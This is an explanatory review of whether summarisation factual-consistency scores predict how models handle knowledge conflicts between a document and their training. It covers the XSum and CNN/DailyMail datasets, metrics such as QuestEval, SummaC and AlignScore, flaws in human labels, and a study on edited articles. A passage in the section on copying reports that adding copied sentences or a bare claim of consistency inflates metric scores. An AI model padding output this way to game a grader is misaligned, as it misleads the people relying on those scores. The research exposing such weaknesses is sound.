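# Do factual consistency scores on summarisation benchmarks predict how a model handles knowledge conflicts?

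## Factual consistency and knowledge conflict: what is being compared

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to produce a short version of a document that keeps its main information. This is usually done with a language model, a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. The summaries tend to be fluent, but they sometimes contain statements that the document does not support. Researchers therefore score models on factual consistency, also called faithfulness, which means whether the document supports everything in the summary. Two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, have long been the usual material for this.

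A model also learns facts about the world during training, and some documents contradict those facts. An article may report a change of government that came after the training data ended, or a medical record may contain a symptom that the textbooks rule out. A summary of such a document should normally give the document's version. Whether a good consistency score is any assurance that a model will do this depends on what the score measures and what kind of assurance we want.

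### Definitions

Current definitions of factual consistency are strict. Under the evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a summary sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it, though the wording may differ. Whether a claim is true of the world, regardless of the source, is a separate property called factuality. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. The summary "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful to that passage. By the same reasoning, a summary that repeats the passage's claim is faithful even though the claim is false.

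One of the two properties can also occur without the other in less contrived cases. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly placed it in 2016. They call this a factual hallucination, meaning correct information that the document does not contain. They found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may include such material, but favoured allowing it when it improves the summary.

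How a grader treats these additions can change a ranking. Bao and colleagues had human annotators separate "benign" hallucinations, which a reader would accept because world knowledge or common sense supports them, from questionable and unwanted ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted against it, and tied for seventh when all three kinds did. The benchmark concentrates on summaries about which automatic detectors disagreed, so these ranks do not describe ordinary use. Lenient grading can also hide failures to handle knowledge conflicts. A lenient grader might forgive "Water is odorless" because it is true, but a model produces the same kind of statement when its training overrides the document.

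Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its parameters during training. Contextual knowledge is what the text it is given contains. A knowledge conflict arises when the text contradicts the stored knowledge. To create conflicts, Longpre and colleagues replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, then asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model answered "Germany". Researchers call a passage altered this way a counterfactual document.

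A document conflicts with a model's knowledge only if the model had learned something different, so an experimenter has to establish what the model had learned. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, relied on dates. The models they studied had no training data from after 2019, so they treated any political office whose holder changed later as a source of conflict. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked each model the same question in several wordings, and counted an answer as the model's belief only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative. None of these methods is fully reliable. A correct answer from an unaltered passage may come entirely from the passage, and a model may never have learned who previously held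 a given office. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendency to agree with its questioner may still bias their results.

With both kinds of document in hand, one can measure a difference. If C stands for a model's factual consistency on a set of documents, then

conflict gap = C(documents that agree with the model's knowledge) − C(documents that contradict it).

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, defined a difference of this form, using the automatic metric QuestEval for C. They call the robustness it measures factual adaptiveness. The "FaithGap" of Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, has the same structure, but C is the share of summaries that a second language model grades as acceptable, and the two documents in each pair differ only in their central claim.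 A gap of zero means that agreement with the model's knowledge makes no difference to C. The summaries can still be poor, since a model that is consistent on only half the documents of each kind also has a gap of zero.

### The two datasets

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from articles on the BBC's website. Many BBC articles open with a one-sentence summary, typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary, the human-written text that serves as a model answer.

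CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, with the bullet points both publishers attach to them. They turned the bullet points into fill-the-gap questions by blanking out one name or other entity at a time. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) then adapted the collection for summarisation in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*. According to *Newsroom* (2018), the typical procedure is to join an article's bullet points into a single summary.

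The table below compares XSum with the version of CNN/DailyMail used in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017). The lengths and the shares of new wording come from Narayan and colleagues, who measured CNN and the Daily Mail separately.

| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | BBC, 2010–2017 | CNN, 2007–2015; Daily Mail, 2010–2015 |
| Article–summary pairs | 226,711 | 312,084 |
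| Pairs for testing | 11,334 | 11,490 |
| Average article | 431 words | about 760 words (CNN), 653 (Daily Mail) |
| Average summary | one sentence, 23 words | 46 words (CNN), 55 (Daily Mail) |
| Summary words absent from the article | 36% | 17% |
| Two-word phrases absent from the article | 83% | 54% |

The last two rows concern abstractiveness, or how far a summary rewords its source. Hermann and colleagues had described the bullet points as abstractive, but the analysis in *Newsroom* found a strong bias towards extraction (copying text from the article). See and colleagues encountered the same bias. Their best model scored 39.5 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, while the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3.

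This difference matters for knowledge conflicts because a model that copies a sentence also copies its facts, so it will be consistent with a false document as easily as with a true one. A model that composes a new sentence has to choose more words, and at each choice it may take the fact from its training data instead of the article. We would therefore expect conflicts to reduce factual consistency more on XSum. One complication is that many of XSum's reference summaries contain details that their articles lack.

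### Reading and remembering

There is a sound reason to expect factual consistency to predict behaviour under conflict: both require the output to depend on the document. A summariser that ignored its input would fail on ordinary news and on counterfactual news alike. The model of See and colleagues, a pointer-generator network, makes the link concrete. At each step it computes a probability, p_gen, of generating a word from its own vocabulary, and leaves the remainder for copying a word from the article:

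P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on occurrences of w in the article).

Here "attention" is the weight the model gives to each position in the article. Lowering p_gen moves probability towards the article's words, whether or not they are true. If models become more consistent through this kind of shift, it should also help them when the article contradicts their training.

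Consistency scores may not predict how a model handles knowledge conflicts because the usual test documents rarely contradict what the model learned in training. When the document and the training data agree, a model can produce the same summary by reading or from memory, and the consistency score doesn't show which it did. Cheang and colleagues illustrate this with PEGASUS, a pre-trained summarisation model. Its summary of a 2015 CNN article about a trip to Iowa by Joe Biden correctly called him Vice President. The training data covered 2015, so the title could have come from the article or from memory. When they ran PEGASUS on a 2021 article that called Biden President, it again wrote "Vice President". They point out that most test articles in the standard benchmarks date from before 2019 and so overlap in time with the models' training data.

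Hermann and colleagues had designed their 2015 dataset to avoid this problem. They observed that a simple statistical model of Daily Mail prose could fill in the X in a headline about whether fish oils help fight prostate X without using the article. They therefore replaced every name and other entity with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time a model processed the text, so that background knowledge would not help. The first summarisation results on the full dataset used text with these markers. See and colleagues returned to the original text, which needed no preprocessing and was closer to what a summariser would handle in practice. However, restoring the real names also allowed models to get facts right from memory again.

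The argument has limits, because an ordinary news story contains many details that a model never saw in training, such as what a witness to a plane crash told a local broadcaster. Unless the training data included the story itself, the model can only be consistent on those details by using the article. The scores therefore do test reading, but they barely test whether a model keeps to the article when the article contradicts what it learned in training.

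An invented example shows how much an average can conceal. Suppose that 2% of the documents in a test set conflict with what the models learned, and that each summary is either consistent or not. Model A is consistent on 95% of the ordinary documents and 90% of the conflicting ones. Model B manages 97% and 20%. Their scores are

A: 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 90 = 94.9%

B: 0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 20 = 95.5%

and B ranks higher, although it gets four in five of the conflicting documents wrong. In general, if *a* is the rate on ordinary documents, *p* the share of conflicting documents and *g* the conflict gap, the score equals *a* − *pg*. B's gap of 77 points costs it only 1.5 points, which its small advantage on ordinary documents more than covers. A would overtake B once conflicting documents made up about 2.8% of the set, and at 10% it would lead by 94.5 to 89.3. With *p* at 2%, any score up to 98%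 is compatible with failure on every conflicting document.

The 2% figure is invented, like the others. The real share is hard to estimate because it depends on both the model and the articles, and it may differ between two models on the same leaderboard.

### Three questions that the literature mixes

"Does consistency predict robustness to conflict?" can mean at least three things: whether models with higher consistency scores tend to have smaller conflict gaps, whether a model's gap shrinks when developers change the model to raise its consistency score, or whether a high score rules out a large gap.

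Comparing different models can give a different answer from changing how one model is trained, and model size is one reason. Longpre and colleagues measured a memorisation ratio, which is how often a model gave the answer it had learned, as a share of the times it gave either that answer or the substitute in the passage. In the T5 family, the ratio rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. If larger models also write more consistent summaries of ordinary news, higher consistency scores would go with higher memorisation ratios across the family, even if some training method improved both consistency and conflict handling in every model. The reverse can also happen, when good training data improves both properties together but a fix aimed at one leaves the other unchanged.

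Song and colleagues combine these questions in a single sentence. After comparing several training and decoding methods, they infer that methods for improving consistency do not necessarily make a model more robust to conflict, and that the two properties are not strongly correlated. A before-and-after comparison can support the first inference. The claim about correlation needs a good number of varied models, each measured on both properties, and a handful of variants of the same base model provides little evidence for it.

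Studies that try to improve models have a different weakness, because their two measurements often come from different tasks. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) tests a decoding method, a way of choosing output words, meant to make a model follow the supplied text more closely. Its consistency scores come from summaries of XSum and CNN/DailyMail articles, while its conflict scores come from questions about altered passages and from proverbs that the model must complete with an unusual ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". Gains on both would be encouraging but would not establish that the summaries themselves had become more robust to knowledge conflicts.

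Perfect performance when text and training agree does not guarantee a low failure rate when they conflict. One counterexample is enough to show this, and Longpre and colleagues found one in question answering. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, so accuracy on the originals was 100% by construction. They then replaced the answer in each passage with a substitute. A model trained on the Natural Questions dataset seldom gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. The models reverted to the original answer most often on examples that they had seen in training or that closely resembled those. The size of these effects may not carry over to summarisation or to newer models, because the study tested short answers about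 single names and used T5, an old model.

### When the source should win

A conflict gap counts as a fault only if the model's job is to report what the source contains, as it usually is in summarisation. Zahraei and colleagues argue that a summariser should pass on a controversial claim as written instead of correcting it, and that a program extracting information from clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. A doctor who reads the extract needs to know what the patient said, and would have no way of noticing if the program had replaced it with something more plausible.

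When a user wants advice rather than a summary, repeating the source can be the wrong response. For example, someone who pastes in a leaflet with a misprinted dose and asks how many tablets to take wants the correct dose. Sun and colleagues built tasks that required the passage alone, the model's own knowledge alone, or both. They also varied how plausible the contradiction was. If a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

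GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, relied too little on the passage in some tasks and too much in others. On tasks that called for the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its own knowledge than when the two agreed. On tasks that called for its own knowledge alone, accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. No setting fixes both problems. Repeating the passage in the prompt made models rely on it more, which helped when the answer was supposed to come from the passage but hurt when it was not. A method that narrows the conflict gap in summaries could therefore make the same model worse at answering from its own knowledge.

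In many real requests, a reader may want to know both what a document claims and whether to believe it. Zahraei and colleagues allow for this in their grading. They accept a summary that reports the claim intact and adds a clearly separate disclaimer, but not one that changes "confirmed" to "alleged".

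## What the standard benchmark scores measure

Zahraei and colleagues had a language model grade each summary. Most other published consistency scores also come from programs, called consistency metrics, because a human grader would have to read every article in full. These metrics reduce the job of comparing a summary with its article to a smaller task that language models do fairly well, such as answering a question or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They all check whether the details in a summary match the article, but not where the summariser got those details.

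### How the metrics work

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, turned the comparison into questions and answers. Their program collects the nouns and names in a summary, and a language model writes a question for each one. A second model answers the question from the article alone. To compare the article's answer with the summary's, the program uses F1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The average over all questions is the summary's precision:

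precision = average of F1(answer from the article, answer in the summary).

Shared words are a crude test of shared meaning. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" score 0, although they name the same organisation. The opposite error matters more for knowledge conflicts. Suppose that an article calls Joe Biden "President" and the summary calls him "Vice President". Half of the summary's words appear in the article's answer, and all of the article's words appear in the summary's, so

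F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

The summary keeps two-thirds of the credit on that question, despite making exactly the kind of mistake that outdated knowledge produces.

The program also works in the other direction. It writes questions from the article, gives more weight to those that a human-written summary would probably answer, and estimates how likely the summary is to contain an answer, right or wrong. This is recall, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

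QuestEval = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

QuestEval can mark a summary down for leaving something out, even if the article supports every word of it. Scialom and colleagues found that precision alone correlated better with human ratings of consistency than the full score did, at 0.465 versus 0.420 on CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.327 versus 0.290 on XSum summaries. Song and colleagues used QuestEval to define their conflict gap, so part of the gap may reflect the summaries' coverage rather than their consistency.

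Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, started from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task learn from pairs of single sentences, and they cope badly with whole articles. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a short article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. Laban and colleagues instead had the model compare every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary. For the same example, it returned these probabilities of entailment:

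| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support that the article offers for that summary sentence, and averages the results:

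(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67.

Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The metric gives the unsupported sentence a low score, but averaging reduces its effect. Under the strict definition of factual consistency, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the lowest sentence score, 0.04, would be the better score for the summary. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the highest value in each column with a learned function of the whole column, which makes it less sensitive to a single outlier, but it still averages over the summary's sentences.

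AlignScore works similarly but uses longer passages. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it splits the article into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summary into sentences. A model trained on data from seven language tasks, including inference, question answering and fact verification, scores each sentence against each chunk. AlignScore then takes each sentence's highest score and averages these scores. Longer chunks let the model combine facts from neighbouring sentences, which it couldn't do if it compared single sentences.

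Vectara, which runs a widely cited hallucination leaderboard, trained a detector called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It takes an article and a summary and returns a number between 0 and 1. According to Kolena's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) Score*, Vectara recommends treating anything under 0.5 as a hallucination, and the underlying model was trained first on inference data and then on summarisation datasets. In its notes on the open version, *hallucination evaluation model*, Vectara suggests testing the detector with "The capital of France is Berlin" as the source and "The capital of France is Paris" as the summary. The detector should flag the summary as a hallucination, even though it is true. The score is therefore meant to measure agreement with the source, though one easy example is little evidence of how detectors treat false documents in general.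 The leaderboard uses a commercial version, which was HHEM-2.3 when Vectara published *Hallucination Detection*.

### Unsupported details in XSum's reference summaries

The dataset itself is another reason a high score on XSum is hard to interpret. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each: the human-written reference and the output of four models. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked every passage the article did not support. They distinguished passages that misrepresented something in the article from passages that added something new. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

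| Source of the summary | Misrepresents the article | Adds new material | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Human-written reference | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The reference summaries added unsupported material more often than any of the models did. This is partly because Narayan and colleagues had cut each reference out of its article, so the remaining text lacked any detail that appeared only in the reference. A model that imitated the references perfectly would write a faithful summary only 23% of the time.

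Training on such references teaches a model to draw on its stored knowledge. During training, the model is given an article and the beginning of the reference, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the next word of the reference more probable. In the Zac Goldsmith example, the reference includes the year 2016, so the adjustment makes "2016" more probable even though the article never mentions it. The model can only get better at such predictions by using stored knowledge or guessing. Nearly three-quarters of the references contain additions, so the model learns to include them when it summarises. This training does not teach it to stop when its stored knowledge conflicts with the article.

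Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the additions to be wrong. BertS2S, the only one of the four models that started from a pre-trained language model, was a partial exception. It produced the largest share of faithful summaries, 26.9%, and also the largest share of summaries that were unfaithful but true, 7.8%. Pre-training seems to have improved both its faithfulness to the source and its recall of facts. If that holds more widely, a model can rank higher on consistency while also becoming better able to answer from memory, but one pre-trained model is weak evidence for a trend.

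Models trained on XSum learn to add information that is not in the article. A current language model that is only prompted to summarise an article has not had that training, so the tendency may be weaker or absent.

### Agreement with human judges

Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human labels. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, scores from an entailment model had a correlation of 0.431 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.044 for a simple question-answering measure. The question-answering measure did poorly partly because a bad summary can produce questions that don't test its errors. For example, a model wrote that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in the article too, and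 counted a match.

By 2021, Laban and colleagues had combined six datasets of labelled summaries into one benchmark. Agreement in the table is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. A dash means each summary had only one annotator.

| Dataset | Articles | Summaries for testing | Labelled consistent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
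| CoGenSumm | CNN/DailyMail | 400 | 49.8% | 0.65 |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 1,250 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Polytope | CNN/DailyMail | 634 | 6.6% | – |
| FactCC | CNN/DailyMail | 503 | 85.0% | – |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 850 | 90.6% | 0.70 |
| FRANK | both | 1,575 | 33.2% | 0.53 |

XSumFaith consists of annotations by Maynez and colleagues. Its 10.2% figure is well below their own, presumably because Laban and colleagues combined the three annotators' marks differently. Pagnoni and colleagues released FRANK in 2021. It covers nine summarisers and sorts errors into seven types, but the crowd-workers who annotated it agreed only moderately.

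The share of consistent summaries varies so much between datasets that plain accuracy would be misleading. A program that called every summary in XSumFaith inconsistent would be right 89.8% of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages a metric's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Blind guessing scores 50% on this measure. SummaC-Conv scored 74.4% over the six datasets, five points higher than earlier methods. AggreFact later pooled several of the same datasets, and Bao and colleagues reported that popular detectors were less than 80% accurate on it.

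The summaries in AggreFact came from models that predate today's general-purpose language models, which make fewer and subtler mistakes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether the metrics could detect such mistakes. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as how many words a summary shares with its article. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier labelled it correctly and with confidence, and "hard" if the classifier was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tried, including QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined most. Annotation errors may explain some of the decline, since mislabelled summaries would also tend to end up in the hard group.

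A second experiment by Ramprasad and Wallace avoids that problem by comparing summaries that contain known errors with versions that a person had minimally corrected. A working metric should score the corrected version higher, but scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not meaningfully improve. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to grade the summaries directly, was the most reliable at raising scores for corrections but not for harmless rewording, although it became less reliable when the source contradicted what it had learned in training. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) likewise found that language models used as graders usually agree with human judgments more closely than other metrics do.

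Bao and colleagues tested twelve detectors on the 660 summaries in FaithBench, all written by language models from 2023 or later. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44.9% to 57.7%. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest, and two versions of HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7% and 51.4%. Bao and colleagues chose these summaries because five popular detectors disagreed about them, which means at least one detector was wrong about each, so the low scores don't show that detectors have become useless.

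In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) reused FaithBench's documents, added summaries by newer models and labelled every sentence from scratch. On the clear-cut sentences, GPT-5 scored 82.5%, while MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to check facts against a document, scored 60.8%. GPT-5 still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences. Its lead may be slightly inflated, because Ding and colleagues used it as one of five models to choose which labels to recheck.

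These accuracies are for single summaries or sentences. A benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands, so a metric's random errors largely cancel out, and a noisy metric can still rank models correctly. But errors that favour one kind of model do not cancel out, however many summaries are averaged.

### How copying raises the score

The best-documented error of this kind favours copied text. Maynez and colleagues observed that an article always entails its own first sentence, so a system that returned only that sentence would do extremely well on an entailment metric. Copying can also raise the score of a summary that contains a mistake. If the summariser in the SummaC example had added a fourth sentence copied word for word from the article, with an entailment probability close to 1, the score would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.75 even though the unsupported sentence remained.

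Ramprasad and Wallace found the same effect in practice when they appended random sentences from the source to summaries that contained errors. For most metrics, this raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini were the exceptions. Adding words with no content, either the fragment "the document discusses" or a bare assertion of consistency, also raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average for SummaC-Conv and the specially trained models. In a hand-picked case, adding one such assertion raised the AlignScore rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76.

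No ordinary summariser pads its output in this way, but summarisers do differ in how much they copy, and those that copy more tend to be more consistent. Laban and colleagues report that, in FRANK's annotations, models trained on XSum, the more abstractive dataset, write a larger share of inconsistent summaries than models trained on CNN/DailyMail. Some of this difference is a real benefit of copying and not a fault in the metrics, since copied sentences are normally faithful. However, the pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly, added new material less often than the other three models that Maynez and colleagues tested, yet it misrepresented the article most often, by joining pieces of it in ways the article did not support.

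Copying makes it harder to tell whether consistency scores predict how a model handles knowledge conflicts. Models that copy heavily will have high consistency scores and small conflict gaps, because copied sentences keep the article's facts. If a comparison includes some of these models, the two measures will correlate, even if the score has no predictive value among models that reword to the same degree. And someone who picks a model for its high score may then ask it to explain an article in simple language, which requires rewording, so copying would no longer keep the facts intact. A fair comparison needs a measure of abstractiveness alongside the consistency score. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports one, the percentage of phrases that do not occur in the article.

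### What the human labels count as faithful

Human labels are the standard for all these metrics, but recent work has found problems with the labels. One is that annotators differ in how much outside knowledge they allow. In an article used by Ding and colleagues, the golfer Jack Nicklaus "became the youngest person to wear a green jacket", which a summary rendered as winning the Masters Tournament. Whether a reader sees this as a paraphrase or an unsupported claim depends on whether they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

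Ding and colleagues give a separate label, Out-Dependent, to summary sentences that follow from the document combined with external knowledge but not from the document alone. A sentence is fabricated if it does not follow even from the two combined and the document does not contradict it. Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They labelled 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful and about 9% Out-Dependent. Most of the rest contained no factual claim.

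A model's error rate can depend heavily on how the middle category is graded. Ding and colleagues labelled only 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful, but another 16% were either Out-Dependent or, much more rarely, ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate is therefore 6% or up to 22%, depending on how strict the grading is. Automatic graders tend to produce the lower figure, because the language models tested in the study mostly classified Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. A summariser that often adds true details from memory therefore loses few points on ordinary news, but the same habit would produce errors once those details were out of date.

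The scheme cannot capture this because Ding and colleagues assume that the document and external knowledge do not contradict each other. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes knowledge conflicts from even this careful benchmark.

Annotators also seem to forgive isolated errors. *Averaging Bias* examines four benchmarks in which people gave each summary a single label. Five language models judged every sentence separately, and the study combined each model's verdicts by taking either the minimum, so that one bad sentence fails the summary, or the mean. If annotators had followed the strict definition, their labels should have correlated better with the minimum. They correlated better with the mean for all five judges on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. With Qwen3-32B as judge on the HaluEval benchmark, the correlations were 0.47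 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

Errors by the judges could produce a similar pattern, since a single false alarm changes the minimum far more than the mean. To rule this out, an annotator checked 492 sentences, and the judges' error rates were below the level at which false alarms could explain the result. The study also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five judges flagged at least one sentence, and an annotator reviewed a sample of the disputed sentences.

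| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence that all five judges rejected | Disputed sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail part | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other parts | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The samples are small, but the labels for AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries are much better than the rest. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so there is nothing to average across sentences. However, *Averaging Bias* finds the same leniency towards single false claims within sentences on two other datasets.

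This leniency matters because knowledge conflicts tend to cause one wrong name or title in an otherwise accurate summary. An annotator who goes by overall impression may accept such a summary, and SummaC and AlignScore will deduct only a fraction of the score. Closer agreement with human labels also doesn't always mean a better metric, because if the labels behave like averages, a metric that averages will agree with them more than one that applies the strict rule.

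### Old test sets and leaked articles

Despite these problems, researchers still use the old datasets and metrics. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) treats CNN/DailyMail as a standard setting and reports AlignScore among its metrics. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for languages with few resources, relies on QuestEval and a related metric.

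Researchers can also use the labelled collections to test a language model as a judge. The model reads an article and a finished summary and decides whether the two are consistent. A good result shows that it can recognise errors, which is a different skill from avoiding them in its own summaries.

Because these collections are old, a model may have seen the test material during training, a problem known as leakage. All the articles in CNN/DailyMail and XSum date from 2017 or earlier, so most of them were online long before today's models were trained. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they have no control over the data used to train Qwen3.5-397B, the open-weights model on which Thomson Reuters built its language model for legal, tax and news work. A developer in that position cannot keep old test articles out of that data. The dates alone do not prove that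 a model saw a particular article, and an outsider without access to the training data can only estimate how many it saw.

Leakage of test articles into training data could raise or lower scores. A model that remembers an article can get its details right without reading closely, which raises its consistency score. A model that remembers the BBC's own opening sentence may reproduce the unsupported details in it, which lowers its score on XSum. If the human labels have leaked as well, a model acting as judge may recall the answers instead of assessing the summaries. Remembered articles tell us the least about knowledge conflicts, because the model's memory and the document agree almost perfectly.

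## The direct test: four summarisation methods scored on both properties

Testing whether consistency predicts behaviour under conflict requires measuring both on the same models. Song and colleagues did this in a March 2024 study. They used several methods to train two models, PEGASUS and BART, to summarise news. For each trained version, they recorded a consistency score on ordinary articles and how far that score dropped on edited ones. Both models are much older and smaller than those now used for summarising, so the results describe an earlier generation. The design is still worth examining closely because no one appears to have repeated the comparison.

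### Building the edited articles

Song and colleagues started from the test articles of XSum and CNN/DailyMail and their reference summaries. A program listed the names that appear in both an article and its summary. It left out dates, times and quantities because a summary can word them in many ways. The researchers tried two ways of checking that the model expected the original name.

In scenario 1, the pre-trained model receives a full stop in place of the article, followed by the reference summary up to the start of the name. If the model gives the name's first token a probability above a threshold, the name counts as part of its parametric knowledge. For PEGASUS on XSum, the threshold was only 0.05. This check did not work for BART, whose knowledge could be detected only when the prompt contained the summary with its names masked out.

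In scenario 2, the pre-trained model reads the original article and the edited one. The pair qualifies if the correct name becomes much less probable after the edit:

P(original name | original article) − P(new name | edited article) > threshold.

The threshold for PEGASUS on XSum was 0.7. Song and colleagues chose the thresholds so that roughly a tenth of the validation articles would qualify.

The new name comes from the training articles and is of the same category as the old one, so a place replaces a place. Song and colleagues ranked the candidates by the probability the pre-trained model assigned to each one at that point in the summary, given the original article. They discarded the top 2%, in case the change was too slight, and divided the rest into Top (2% to 25%), Middle (25% to 75%) and Bottom (75% to 100%) groups. A name from the Bottom group should conflict most with the model's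 predictions.

Finally, the program replaces the full name throughout the article and the reference, then the individual words of the name. If "Rupert Grint" replaces "Daniel Radcliffe", a later "Radcliffe" becomes "Grint". For PEGASUS on XSum, scenario 2 with Middle replacements produced 1,163 edited pairs.

### Two measures of the damage

The first measure, M_CL, uses conditional likelihood, the probability of a word given the text before it:

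M_CL = P(original name | original article) − P(new name | edited article).

The formula is the same as in scenario 2, but the probabilities now come from the model after it has learned to summarise. In both cases the model's input also includes the reference summary up to the name, and the formula uses only the probability of the name's first token. If a summariser gave "Turkey" a probability of 0.90 in the original and gave its replacement a probability of 0.20 in the edited version, M_CL would be 0.70.

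The second measure, M_FC, is the conflict gap in QuestEval scores for summaries the model writes itself (the score on original articles minus the score on edited ones).

Lower is better for both M_CL and M_FC, but a weak model can also have a low M_CL. A summariser that gave the correct name a probability of only 0.1 in both articles would have an M_CL of 0. M_FC has the weaknesses of QuestEval, including partial credit for wrong names and a penalty for omissions.

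Song and colleagues found larger drops in scenario 2 than in scenario 1, especially on XSum, and concluded that scenario 2 detects the model's knowledge more accurately. The difference in M_CL is weak evidence for this. Scenario 2 keeps only articles on which the pre-trained model shows a large drop, and M_CL then measures the same drop in a model trained from it, so M_CL would be high even if the drop had little to do with knowledge. The M_FC results are better evidence because they depend on the summaries the model writes.

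### The four methods

Plain fine-tuning, the baseline, trains the model to reproduce the reference summaries. The other three methods were all designed to improve factual consistency.

The data filtering method comes from Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They removed sentences from the reference summaries that contained a name missing from the article, then trained on the rest.

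The decoding method, from *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), changes how a trained model chooses its words. Before choosing the next word, the model drafts the rest of the summary for each of several candidates. An automatic metric scores the drafts for faithfulness, and the scores influence the choice. Song and colleagues applied this method to the plain fine-tuned models without changing their weights.

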